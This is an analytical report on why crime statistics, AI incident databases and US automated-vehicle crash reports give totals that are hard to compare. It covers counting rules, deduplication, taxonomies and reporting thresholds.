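Sweden and Switzerland give the same answers about their counting rules, but Sweden's rate is eleven times as high. Swiss law at the time recognised rape only when a man coerced a woman into intercourse, so the legal definition probably explains much of the gap. England and Wales has the highest rate even though its counting rules reduce the count. English law defines rape by the absence of consent, and inspectors had pushed the police to record more of the sexual offences that victims reported. Counting rules are therefore only one of several things that affect these rates, and nobody can correct a national figure from the table alone.

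The answers are not always reliable. In the Sourcebook's table, Greece, Romania, Sweden and Switzerland count an offence by several people as two or more offences, while the accompanying text lists only Denmark as doing so. *The Effect of Counting Rules on Cross-National Comparisons of Homicide* (Buil-Gil, Pina-Sánchez and Aebi, 2026), which relies mainly on Eurostat's information, lists only Kosovo. The sources may refer to different years or offences, but using the wrong answer would make the comparison worse. Eurostat collects similar information and publishes it alongside the figures, but does not use it to adjust them.

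### How much do the rules move the rates?

In 2008 Aebi tested one of these rules, the one that sets when a crime is recorded, using 2003 crime figures from 35 countries. He chose it because it affects every offence, whereas a rule about repeated offences affects only crimes that happen more than once. He compared countries that record a crime when somebody reports it with those that wait until the police finish investigating.

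| Offence | Average rate in countries that record at the time of the report |
|---|---|
| All recorded crime | 2% higher |
| Completed homicide | 128% higher |
| Assault | 142% higher |
| Robbery | 200% higher |
| Major theft | 462% higher |

Countries that record crimes early had higher rates for almost every offence. The exception was ordinary theft, because Armenia and Turkey had very low figures. A third group of countries records crimes partway through the investigation. Aebi expected its rates to fall between those of the other two groups, but they did for only six of fourteen offences.

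The homicide result shows why these percentages cannot measure the effect of the rule. Police rarely decide after an investigation that an apparent murder was something else, so late recording could hardly cut the homicide count by more than half. Much of the gap must come from real differences in violence between the groups of countries. Aebi warned that the comparison did not prove that counting rules caused the differences, and that countries with late recording might have less crime.

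The 2026 study by Buil-Gil and colleagues deals with much of this problem by using death records. They compared police homicide figures from 41 European countries between 1998 and 2022 with three sets of estimates based largely on death certificates. In simplified form, their model is:

log(police count) = a + b × log(homicides in death records) + c × (1 if police record at the time of the report, otherwise 0) + other rules

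The death records serve as a measure of the real level of homicide, so *c* measures how much higher the police count is in countries with early recording than in other countries with a similar number of killings. The estimates of *c* were between 0.12 and 0.14. Because the model uses logarithms, a value of 0.13 multiplies the count by about 1.14 (e^0.13), and the study puts the effect at roughly 13–15%. This is much more believable than the 128% in the raw comparison, but it is still imprecise, since the margin of error included zero with two of the three sets of death records.

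The model also showed police counts 23–36% higher in countries that include deaths from terrorism than in those that do not. This result is harder to accept, because terrorism killed an average of only 181 people a year in Europe between 1998 and 2020, far too few to raise the homicide count by a quarter in a typical year. The two groups of countries probably differ in some other way that the model did not include.

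### Homicide as an anchor

Researchers who compare crime between countries usually start with homicide. A killing normally leaves a body, the police investigate almost every case they discover, and a doctor's death certificate provides a second record. Victims of other crimes may not report them, and robbery and rape have no equivalent of a death certificate.

Even so, countries disagree about what belongs under the heading. The largest differences come from attempted killings, as these figures from Aebi and colleagues show.

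| Homicides per 100,000 people, 2021 | Including attempts | Completed only |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 15.6 | 0.7 |
| Belgium | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Ukraine | 7.9 | 7.8 |

The Netherlands appears to have twice Ukraine's homicide rate if the count includes attempts, but Ukraine's rate is eleven times the Dutch one if it includes only deaths. Police can also disagree about whether an attacker meant to kill, so a stabbing may be an attempted homicide in one country and an assault in another.

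Rarer cases cause smaller differences between countries' figures. Buil-Gil and colleagues found that 17 of the 41 countries classify euthanasia as homicide. Some countries leave out killings by state officials that others include.

Death records are an imperfect standard too. On average, the police counts were 31% above the World Health Organization's raw death records but 10% below its adjusted estimates. When Buil-Gil and colleagues corrected national homicide rates for under-recording and for differences in rules, countries moved by an average of 4.2 places in the ranking. Portugal rose from 27th to 17th, and the correction based on death records accounted for nine of those ten places. The ranking therefore depends heavily on which death records a researcher uses. Homicide is still the best benchmark available, but it is much more reliable for broad comparisons, such as Ukraine with the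 Netherlands, than for ranking countries with similar rates.

### Classifying acts by behaviour

The *LINCS Final Report on Offences Definitions* (2024) warns that national figures are not directly comparable even when the offences seem to have the same name in translation. The International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes, which two UN commissions endorsed in 2015, addresses this by classifying offences by what people do, whatever national law calls them. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which developed the classification, defines its basic unit as an act or event that constitutes a criminal offence. The National Academies' panel adapted this classification for its American proposal.

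The classification sorts acts by four criteria: policy area, target (a person, property or the state, for example), seriousness and the means used. Its eleven broad sections divide into narrower categories over as many as four levels. Rape with force is classified as follows.

| Level | Code | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03 | Injurious acts of a sexual nature |
| 2 | 0301 | Sexual violence |
| 3 | 03011 | Rape |
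| 4 | 030111 | Rape with force |

Rape without force has its own code at the fourth level of the international classification, so a country with a broad law can publish a figure that excludes those cases, to compare with figures from countries with narrower laws.

Tags record further details. Some describe the event, such as whether the perpetrator completed the act, used a weapon or committed it through a computer. Others give the age and sex of the victim and perpetrator and the relationship between them. A statistician can use the relationship tag to find all violence between partners, from threats to killings, without a separate category for domestic violence. One event can also carry several tags, which avoids the loss of information under the American hierarchy rule.

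Each country then draws up a mapping table that assigns every offence in its national law to an international category. In the following invented example, country X defines rape by lack of consent, while country Y requires force but has a separate offence of sexually abusing a helpless person.

| National offence | Recorded | Rape with force | Rape without force |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: rape | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
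| Y: rape | 500 | 500 | 0 |
| Y: abuse of a helpless person | 300 | 0 | 300 |

Under the national headings, X seems to have twice as many rapes as Y. After mapping, X has 600 rapes with force, 20% more than Y's 500. Y's offences are easy to map because each fits one category. X's offence covers two categories, so a clerk can divide the 1,000 cases only if the police noted whether the attacker used force. Otherwise somebody has to read the files, as happened in the American states whose laws did not fit the FBI's codes.

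### Adoption and its limits

Ten years after the endorsement, countries were still working to apply the classification. National statistical offices and justice agencies met in Seoul in November 2025 to review progress and discuss the classification's future, according to UNODC-KOSTAT CoE's *The CoE hosts a global International Classification of Crime for Statistical Purposes* (2025). UNODC supports the work through regional centres run with the statistical offices of South Korea and Mexico. Eurostat asks European countries to follow the classification when they submit data.

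The evidence on homicide suggests that European countries have adopted the international classification of crime only in part. Buil-Gil and colleagues found that 7 of 38 countries included every kind of killing the classification requires, and 11 of 37 left out everything it excludes. Only Switzerland did both. Since homicide is the easiest serious crime to define, compliance may well be lower for other crimes.

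A country can follow the definitions and still undercount crimes. Balkan countries met an average of 87% of the requirements for homicide, compared with 74% in western Europe, but most Balkan countries rose in the ranking after the researchers corrected for under-recording. Countries that use the same category may also record a crime at different stages. Of the 41 countries, 22 record a homicide when it is reported, 12 during the investigation and seven after it.

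New kinds of crime are also hard to classify under a system from 2015. The tag for computer-related crime can show that a fraud happened online, but not how it worked. In 2025, statisticians were drafting a separate framework for measuring cybercrime, according to *International Efforts to Harmonize Measurement of Cybercrime* (Rausis, 2025).

The most important limit is that the classification covers only acts that are crimes. If one country bans an act and another permits it, the second country has no offence to map to the classification. Describing the act by behaviour shows where data is missing but cannot supply it.

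### A sexual deepfake under two laws

Suppose a man uses an AI tool to turn a colleague's holiday photo into a fake nude picture, then posts it on a website without her consent. In England and Wales, sharing the picture is a sexual offence, because the law covers images that only appear to show the person. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 also made it an offence to create such a picture of an adult without consent. In the United States, the federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025 covers publication but not creation. If the victim is an adult, publication is an offence only if the publisher intended harm or caused it.

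| What the man does | England and Wales | United States, federal law | Shared category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the picture and keeps it | Creating an intimate image | No offence under the 2025 act | None |
| Posts it without consent | Sharing an intimate image | Publishing a "digital forgery", if the harm test is met | Publishing a fake sexual image without consent |

The 2015 classification has no category for sexual deepfakes. Statisticians could put the shared behaviour under non-physical sexual assault or under invasion of privacy, but the totals would be comparable only if both countries chose the same category. They could use existing tags to record that the man committed the act through a computer and knew the victim, but would need a new tag to record that he used AI.

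Suppose that in each country 1,000 men make one such picture, 400 of them post it, and the police learn of every case. If English police counted creation and sharing separately, they would record 1,400 offences. Under their present rule of one crime per incident, they would record 1,000. Under American federal law, at most 400 of the cases would be offences. If both countries counted only publication, each would record 400, provided every American case met the harm test.

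The 600 pictures that nobody posted would still appear only in the English figures. The OECD's definition of an AI incident does not require a crime, so a register could include those cases in both countries if the women were harmed, for example after finding the pictures on a shared computer.

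## Three public AI incident databases and why their totals differ

An incident register can include a harmful deepfake that breaks no law, but only if its compilers hear about it. Three public databases draw mainly on the news: the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository. Around mid-2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

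The OECD monitor lists more than six times as many incidents as the AI Incident Database, partly because its software scans far more news than the database's contributors can read. The monitor also often splits one event into several entries.

### How a news story becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by mid-2026, and 123 named contributors accounted for 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they come across in their ordinary reading, though some set up keyword alerts. The total therefore depends heavily on what a small group of people happens to read.

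An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. In the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. If it would, the event does not qualify.

The guide also limits "near harm", which the database counts as an incident, to cases where something outside the AI system prevented the harm. Editors record a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down as designed.

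An article about a risk that has not yet led to a specific event is classed as an "issue" instead of an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category because such articles were piling up in the editors' queue. One reported that China was developing an AI "prosecutor", and another that small changes to street signs could fool image-recognition software. Issues are close to what the OECD calls hazards.

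If the article describes an incident, the editor searches for an existing record of it. An article from a second newspaper, a later lawsuit or a regulator's response goes into the same record as an additional report. The copy of the database used in *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) held 3,805 reports on 815 incidents, so counting reports instead of incidents would have given a total nearly five times as high. Editors match reports to incidents by hand, and Russo and colleagues warn that the editors' judgements may be inconsistent. They tested software that ranks existing incidents by their similarity to a new report, so that an editor can check the most likely matches first.

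The AIAAIC repository also relies on people to select its cases. Its definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote, covers a sudden event that "becomes public" and "causes or potentially causes harm". This is broader than the OECD's definition of an incident because it includes potential harm, and the repository also includes controversies. The definition is unusual in requiring that the event become public, so a harm that nobody reports doesn't count as an incident, whereas in the other two databases it is a missing case.

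The OECD monitor has used language models to select its entries since November 2024. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups articles about the same happening. The monitor takes the groups tagged with AI-related topics, such as facial recognition, which number about 1,000 a day.
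2. A small language model discards groups that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories.
3. The models then classify each article separately, and the most common label decides how the monitor classifies the event.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and type of harm, using three articles from different outlets.
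5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether any of them belongs with the new event. If none does, the monitor opens a new entry.

Because of step 3, how the press covers an event can change what the monitor counts. If one article describes an injury and two discuss what might go wrong next time, the monitor may classify the event as a hazard and leave it out of the incident total.

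The OECD says in one place that this produces around 10 entries a day, and in another an average of 30. The monthly total at the start of 2026 was 435, or about 14 a day.

### One death, four entries

The monitor adds new articles to an event for four days. The OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to be recorded as a separate event, despite the similarity check in step 5. This can easily happen with serious incidents, which newspapers often return to months later.

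Suppose a teenager dies in March 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot, and the press returns to the story three times.

| News story | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024: the death | New incident | New entry |
| September 2024: the parents sue | Added to the same incident | Probably a new entry |
| January 2025: a feature on chatbots and suicide retells the case | Added to the same incident, or filed as an issue | Probably a new entry |
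| June 2025: the company settles | Added to the same incident | Probably a new entry |
| **Total for 2024** | **1** | **Up to 2** |
| **Total for 2025** | **0** | **Up to 2** |

The AI Incident Database records the death under 2024, because its editors use the date of the event where they can. The OECD monitor uses the date of the news report, so it could show as many incidents in 2025 as in 2024 even though nobody came to harm in 2025. The feature article is a composite entry, which describes a pattern or several cases instead of a single event. Mengesha and colleagues found many more duplicates and composites in the OECD monitor than in the AI Incident Database.

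Harms often appear in a database late. *Whose Risks Count?*, by Allmendinger and colleagues, compared the date on which harm began with the date in the database for incidents where both were known. The median gap was 117 days, and a quarter of the gaps were longer than 485 days. Many harms therefore appear under the wrong year.

The monitor's series also has a break in November 2024, when a new method replaced the older machine-learning software that had selected the entries. The OECD is reclassifying the old entries with the new method, but until it finishes, any comparison of 2024 with 2025 partly reflects the change of software.

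### When the same failure happens again

A chatbot can give the same dangerous answer to thousands of people, and no team of editors could write a record for each. McGregor and colleagues expected generative AI to make this problem much worse, so in 2022 they introduced the "variant", an incident that involves the same AI system as one already in the database and has similar causes and harms. They hoped that collections of variants would also help developers test new systems against known failures.

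Editors still have to decide which repeated failures deserve their own full record. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues note in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) that the database has separate entries for crashes involving the same models of car. It also has a single entry for a federal investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal crashes, so one death can add as much to the total as a dozen.

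The number of victims per incident varies just as widely. In 2018 a robot in an Amazon warehouse punctured a can of bear repellent, and 54 workers needed treatment. The database counts this as one incident. It also has one entry for the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities, relying partly on a discriminatory algorithm, wrongly accused families of fraud, and many children went into foster care. Paeth and colleagues ask whether the harm to each family should count as a separate incident, but do not settle the question.

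The editors' guide allows an entry for a whole campaign alongside entries for events within it, as long as both are useful and well supported. For example, the database has broad entries on Russia's use of AI for disinformation and a separate one on a deepfake that targeted Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president. This helps readers find either subject, but the total then mixes campaigns with single events and may include an event such as the deepfake twice.

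### Merging the databases

Allmendinger and colleagues merged all three databases into one list. They first joined records that shared an article link or an AI Incident Database number. They then used a language model to screen the OECD entries that the other two databases did not cover, keeping only those in which an AI system had contributed to actual harm. Next, they used software to find records with similar wording dated within 45 days of each other, and a language model to classify which of these described the same incident.

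The merged list has 9,001 incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. Of these, 2,872 came from the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, and the other 6,129 came only from the OECD monitor. So the monitor's wide search finds many incidents that the other databases' human editors miss. But those 6,129 are fewer than half of the 14,530 entries the monitor already held in mid-2026. The rest were mostly hazards, irrelevant stories, duplicates, or events the other two databases had covered.

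The model was instructed to keep two records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident, because "a missed merge leaves a duplicate, whereas a wrong merge erases an incident". This is a sensible rule for a list that other researchers will search, but it makes the total too high whenever a doubtful pair is one incident. The 45-day limit may have the same effect, since a report of a lawsuit a year after the harm is harder to match. Most of the remaining duplicates are probably among the OECD entries, because that monitor produces the most duplicates before merging.

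*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used 9,705 entries from the same three databases and represented each entry by one news article. This total is close to 9,001 but does not confirm it, because 9,001 is a count of merged incidents, not database entries.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a smaller project, collected 602 candidate records of failures and security flaws in AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. A person reviewed every proposed match, and merging the duplicates reduced the total to 487. The registry's stated counting unit is a disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability, however many victims or articles there are. It includes a record of each merging decision, so that others can check how the researchers reached the total.

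In principle, the overlap between two databases could also show how many incidents both have missed. Suppose one database has 200 incidents, another has 300, and 100 are in both. The second database contains half of the incidents in the first. If it contains half of all incidents, the total is 600. But this works only if incidents in one database are no more likely than others to be in the other database. The AI databases probably draw on many of the same news stories, so famous incidents tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate of 600 too low. Kumar and colleagues reject this use of their own duplicates for the same reason.

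In 2022 McGregor and colleagues planned a shared identifier for incidents that appear in several databases. If every database used it, nobody would need software to estimate which records describe the same incident. In 2026 Allmendinger and colleagues still had to match records largely by similar wording.

Press coverage matters so much because companies rarely disclose incidents themselves. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 of the merged incidents with the American securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported only 33, or 1.7%. Securities rules require companies to disclose what matters to investors, and a single chatbot failure may be trivial for a company as large as Alphabet, so these omissions were not necessarily illegal. The figure leaves out private companies such as OpenAI, which the researchers linked to more incidents than any listed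 company except Alphabet.

### Chatbots and self-harm in two databases

Mengesha and colleagues also ran their search for chatbots and self-harm, described earlier, on the OECD monitor. In the AI Incident Database, both matching entries for 2024 were about individual suicides. Of the twelve for 2025, six were about individuals, three described safety tests that produced harmful replies, and three were composites, such as a warning from the American Psychological Association about chatbots on Character.AI.

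The OECD monitor had eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and composites, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

| Matching entries | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, all | 2 | 12 | 6 times |
| AI Incident Database, individual cases | 2 | 6 | 3 times |
| OECD monitor, all | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10 times |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 | 3 times |

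The raw totals rose at very different rates, and the OECD monitor's change of software in late 2024 may explain part of its tenfold rise. The number of individual cases tripled in both databases, although with so few cases the exact match could easily be a coincidence. For 2025, the OECD monitor had more than six times as many matching entries as the AI Incident Database but only half as many individual cases, so a large total is a poor sign of good coverage.

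Neither database could show how often chatbots reply harmfully, because most such conversations never reach the press. No chatbot company publishes a full count of the relevant conversations either, so Mengesha and colleagues built up their estimates in several steps:

1. They took the number of people who use ChatGPT each week and scaled it up to cover other chatbots, using each company's share of web traffic.
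2. They assumed that 18% of those users were American, as for ChatGPT.
3. They applied OpenAI's statement that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.
4. They used the results of OpenAI's tests to estimate how often the reply was harmful. This gave about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October, as OpenAI introduced newer models.

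The monthly counts add up to 2.4 million harmful conversations out of 4 million in 2024, and 4 million out of 12 million in 2025.

The paper makes a mistake when it calculates the change in harm per conversation. It gives the result as "3/1.7 = 0.55", but 3 divided by 1.7 is about 1.8. The division should be the other way round, with the growth in harm on top. Without rounding, the calculation is:

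**(4 ÷ 12) ÷ (2.4 ÷ 4) = 0.333 ÷ 0.600 ≈ 0.56**

The rate of harmful replies fell by about 44% from 2024 to 2025. The paper's conclusion that each conversation became safer still follows from its estimates.

That conclusion depends almost entirely on step 4. The researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant conversations by the share of harmful replies, so dividing harmful conversations by relevant ones returns the same share, averaged over the year. If OpenAI's 0.15% were twice the true figure, correcting it would halve both estimates but leave the 44% fall unchanged. The number of users matters only because busier months count for more in the average. The main evidence that chatbots became safer is therefore OpenAI's tests of its own models.

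Those tests used difficult conversations, so 60% may be too high for ordinary ones. Many of the best-known deaths also involved teenagers, who heavily use other companies' role-playing chatbots. Those chatbots may have improved less than ChatGPT, or not at all.

Annual totals also don't show what happened during 2025. The paper's assumptions give the following weekly figures for the first and last months of the period.

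| United States, per week | January 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 34 million | 243 million |
| Users with relevant conversations (0.15%) | 51,000 | 365,000 |
| Share of replies that are harmful | 60% | 8% |
| **Harmful conversations** | **31,000** | **29,000** |

The weekly number of harmful conversations was slightly lower at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024, despite a sevenfold increase in users. It must have peaked in between. If the number of users grew steadily during 2025, there were about 150,000 harmful conversations a week in July, just before the newer models arrived. The annual totals show harm rising by two-thirds, but under the same assumptions it fell by about 80% in the second half of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period. They also conclude that population surveys and companies'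 own data would measure such a private harm better than incident databases can.

### Classifying the harm

Researchers have classified the incidents in the AI Incident Database using several taxonomies, or systems of categories, each designed to answer a different question.

| Taxonomy | Question | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology | What harm occurred? | Whether the harm is tangible, such as an injury or financial loss, or intangible; whether it has happened or only might |
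| GMF (Goals, Methods and Failures) | Why did the system fail? | The system's purpose, the technology it uses, and the technical cause of the failure |
| MIT causal taxonomy | How did the risk arise? | Who or what caused it, whether it was intentional, and when it arose |
| MIT domain taxonomy | What kind of risk was it? | One of 24 subdomains in seven domains, such as privacy or misinformation |

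In the voice-clone fraud discussed earlier, a father sends $9,000 to a caller who sounds like his daughter. How this incident is recorded depends heavily on the taxonomy. CSET's annotators would record a tangible financial loss. GMF has little to classify because the voice generator worked as the criminal wanted, and Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that the taxonomy fits malicious uses poorly. The MIT domain taxonomy has a subdomain for fraud and scams.

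Researchers can also lose information when they apply a taxonomy. Allmendinger and colleagues assigned each incident only to the MIT subdomain that matched its main risk. The voice-clone case would count as fraud but not as a privacy incident, even though the father's bank details were lost. This works much like the American hierarchy rule, although a separate label in their data can record several types of harm per incident.

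None of these taxonomies covers the whole AI Incident Database, according to Sidhu and colleagues. In 2024, annotators had applied CSET to 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents and GMF to 188. A chart of harms based on the CSET labels would have left out more than 70% of the incidents.

### Do different people choose the same label?

Two people who sort the same incidents will agree on some of them by luck. Researchers often allow for this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

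**κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)**

Suppose two coders divide 100 incidents into fraud and everything else, and each calls half of them fraud. They would agree on about 50 by chance. If they agree on 90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.80. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

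Allmendinger and colleagues used one language model to label all the incidents and a smaller one to label a tenth of them independently. They ran the comparison three times.

| Label | Kappa between the two models |
|---|---|
| Type of risk (MIT subdomain) | 0.88–0.90 |
| Provider of the AI system | 0.86–0.92 |
| Who suffered the harm | 0.76–0.83 |
| Where the harm arose (in the system, in its use, or in society) | 0.73–0.80 |
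| Deployer of the AI system | 0.66–0.84 |

These are high scores, but both models come from Anthropic and may make the same mistakes. A comparison with a human coder on 100 incidents is better evidence, and gave a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. All of these scores measure agreement about how to describe incidents already listed. The total depends more on agreement about whether two records describe the same incident, which these scores don't measure.

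Other tests are weaker. Paeth and colleagues found that clearer definitions and examples reduced disagreement between CSET's annotators but did not remove it, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences. The AI Incident Database's instructions for CSET let annotators answer "maybe" when they can't tell whether a system used AI or only fixed rules. Mengesha and colleagues compared their language model with a panel of people on two questions and found that the model differed from the people no more than the people differed from each other, but they concede that the comparison was too small to prove much. For the Agent Incident Registry, a second person checked every label but could see what the first had chosen, so Kumar and colleagues did not publish an agreement score.

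### Databases built for learning

According to Paeth and colleagues, the editors of the AI Incident Database collect incidents to make similar ones less likely. The editors never set out to measure how much harm AI does, which is a good answer to many of these criticisms. The bear-repellent accident is equally useful to an engineer designing a warehouse robot whether the database holds 1,400 incidents or 1,600. For this purpose, a duplicate wastes a little time, but a missing case could lead somebody to repeat the mistake.

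The editors also deliberately host several taxonomies, because they assume that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues largely defend this choice. They argue that taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions, whereas conflicting definitions cause trouble because a definition can determine who has a legal duty to report. This is convincing unless someone needs a national or yearly total for each type of harm, which requires at least one taxonomy that annotators have applied to every incident.

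A database for learning can also change its rules as its editors learn. The AI Incident Database describes its criteria as adaptive, with a growing set of rules for accepting or rejecting reports. This is sensible because the technology changes so quickly, but it makes older and newer figures harder to compare. For instance, the 2026 guide does not require editors to go back and identify the AI products involved in old incidents, so a count of incidents by product may rise only because newer records are more complete.

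The defence that a database is meant for learning works less well for the OECD monitor, because the OECD presents it as an evidence base for policy. Governments will probably want to know whether harm is increasing and where. The OECD warns that the monitor probably covers only a subset of the world's incidents. Its paper *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides the coverage into 14 themes and compares each theme's share over time, to avoid relying on totals.

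Shares can mislead too. If 20 of 100 entries are about privacy one year and 20 of 200 the next, privacy's share falls from 20% to 10% only because other subjects received more news coverage.

The OECD is developing a way for people to submit incidents directly, and it plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions. These sources should reveal harms that journalists miss, but they will raise the total even if the amount of harm stays the same. If the OECD keeps publishing a separate count based only on news reports, readers can see how much of the increase comes from the new sources.

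## Crash reports for automated vehicles in the United States

The United States has a source of data on automated vehicle crashes that does not depend on the press. Since June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, has required companies to report these crashes to it directly. Its *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) is an early example of mandatory incident reporting for AI systems and has been amended three times.

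### Who reports, and what counts as a crash

The order covers automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance systems. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least on certain roads or in certain conditions. A Level 2 system, which millions of private cars have, steers and controls the car's speed, but a human driver has to watch the road the whole time.

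Only companies that NHTSA names have to report. There were 106 of them in 2026, including car makers, software developers and robotaxi operators, so the duty falls on both providers and deployers. Under the current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

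A crash is any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The order covers a crash only if it happens on a public road and the system was engaged at some point between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. If a driver assistance system switches off two seconds before the car hits a barrier, the order still covers the crash.

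A vehicle can be involved in a crash without touching anything. Suppose a robotaxi brakes sharply for no reason, and the driver behind swerves and hits a cyclist. If anyone alleges that the robotaxi contributed, its operator must report the crash, though it would not have to report a near miss.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice", which means information from any source, such as a customer's complaint or a newspaper article, whether or not the company has checked it.

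### Three amendments and their breaks

The first amendment to the original order took effect only weeks later, in August 2021. The table shows how the main thresholds have changed since then. A vulnerable road user is anyone outside a car or similar vehicle, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist.

| In force from | More serious crashes, both technologies | Other crashes, automated driving only |
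|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Within one day: death, hospital treatment, airbag, tow-away, or a vulnerable road user involved | All, monthly |
| May 2023 | Within one day: death, hospital treatment, or a vulnerable road user involved. Within five days: airbag or tow-away | All, monthly |
| June 2025 | Within five days: death, hospital treatment, airbag, or a vulnerable road user struck. Tow-aways count for automated driving only | Monthly, if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved |

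The 2023 amendment mainly gave companies more time to file some reports, which does not change a yearly total. It also revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*), and this can change which crashes qualify.

The 2025 amendment caused a much larger break. Driver assistance crashes that lead only to a tow-away no longer count, and neither do many minor robotaxi crashes. Until June 2025, an operator had to report a crash in which a car tapped its waiting robotaxi from behind and did $600 of damage without hurting anyone. The operator no longer has to report that crash, but must still report one with the same damage if the robotaxi rolled backwards into the car.

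NHTSA also changed its charts to sort crashes by the system that was engaged rather than the system fitted to the vehicle. Some companies had confused the two technologies in earlier reports, and NHTSA is still working with them to correct the records.

The new rules replaced the old ones on 16 June 2025, with no period in which reports were collected under both. A researcher could still apply the new rules to the old reports, as Rantala did with American crime records. Removing tow-away crashes that involved only driver assistance would be fairly easy. The $1,000 threshold would be harder, because the researcher would often have to guess the cost of the damage from the description.

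NHTSA considered further changes in 2026 but made none. Its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), published in May, responds to fourteen public comments. The agency declined to add near misses or independent checks of the reports, mostly because of the extra work for companies. It also kept the 30-second rule, partly because changing it could make trends harder to compare with those under earlier versions of the order. The current order expires in April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

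### What the totals include

NHTSA estimates that companies will file about 9,100 first reports a year under the current rules.

| Expected first reports per year | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Due within five days | 3,704 | 2,810 |
| Due monthly | None required | 2,615 |
| **Total** | **3,704** | **5,425** |

These figures are forecasts, although NHTSA says the one for driver assistance is consistent with the reports it has received. The agency also expects 445 updates to earlier reports, so counting every filing would give a total of 9,574.

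Automated driving produces more crash reports than driver assistance, even though far fewer vehicles use it. Much of the difference is due to the lower reporting threshold for automated driving, since almost half of the expected reports concern crashes that a maker of driver assistance would not have to report.

One crash can also produce several reports. Before June 2025, three separate companies that operated a robotaxi, wrote its software and built the car might all have had to report the same crash. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that duplicate reports gave investigators little useful information and sometimes confused them. Now one report is normally enough, unless another company has materially different information. NHTSA gives reports of the same crash a shared identifier, but this identifier can be wrong or missing if a company enters the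 vehicle's details incorrectly.

Companies also differ greatly in their ability to detect crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that some cars send crash data to the maker almost immediately, while the makers of other cars may hear of a crash only if the owner contacts them. Even then, the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on.

Suppose two makers' cars each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One maker receives data from its cars and learns of 90, while the other relies on complaints and learns of 20. The first appears to have four and a half times as many crashes, although its cars are just as safe. The second has broken no rule, because a maker has to report a crash only once it has notice of it. A company could therefore keep its reported total low by collecting less data.

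Tesla accounts for most of the driver assistance reports. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. Tesla's cars also transmit data to the company, so better detection of crashes probably adds to its total. The reports alone do not show how much each factor contributes.

NHTSA looks for missing crashes by checking police reports, news articles and consumer complaints. These checks can catch a company that hides a crash it knew about, but they do not make manufacturers equally able to detect crashes. Consumer Reports (2025), the American consumer organisation, argued that the 2025 amendment still did too little about underreporting by companies.

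### Crashes double, miles triple

The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles drive. In 2026 NHTSA again declined to ask for mileage, because the order is meant to give early warning of defects and the agency can request mileage during an investigation. A single crash may be enough to reveal a defect. But finding out whether the vehicles are becoming safer also requires mileage, as in this invented example.

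| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | 10 million | 30 million | Tripled |
| Crashes | 20 | 40 | Doubled |
| **Crashes per million miles** | **2.0** | **1.33** | **Down by a third** |

The company's crashes have doubled from 20 to 40, but its vehicles now crash less often per mile. The total matters as well as the rate, because 40 crashes harm more people than 20.

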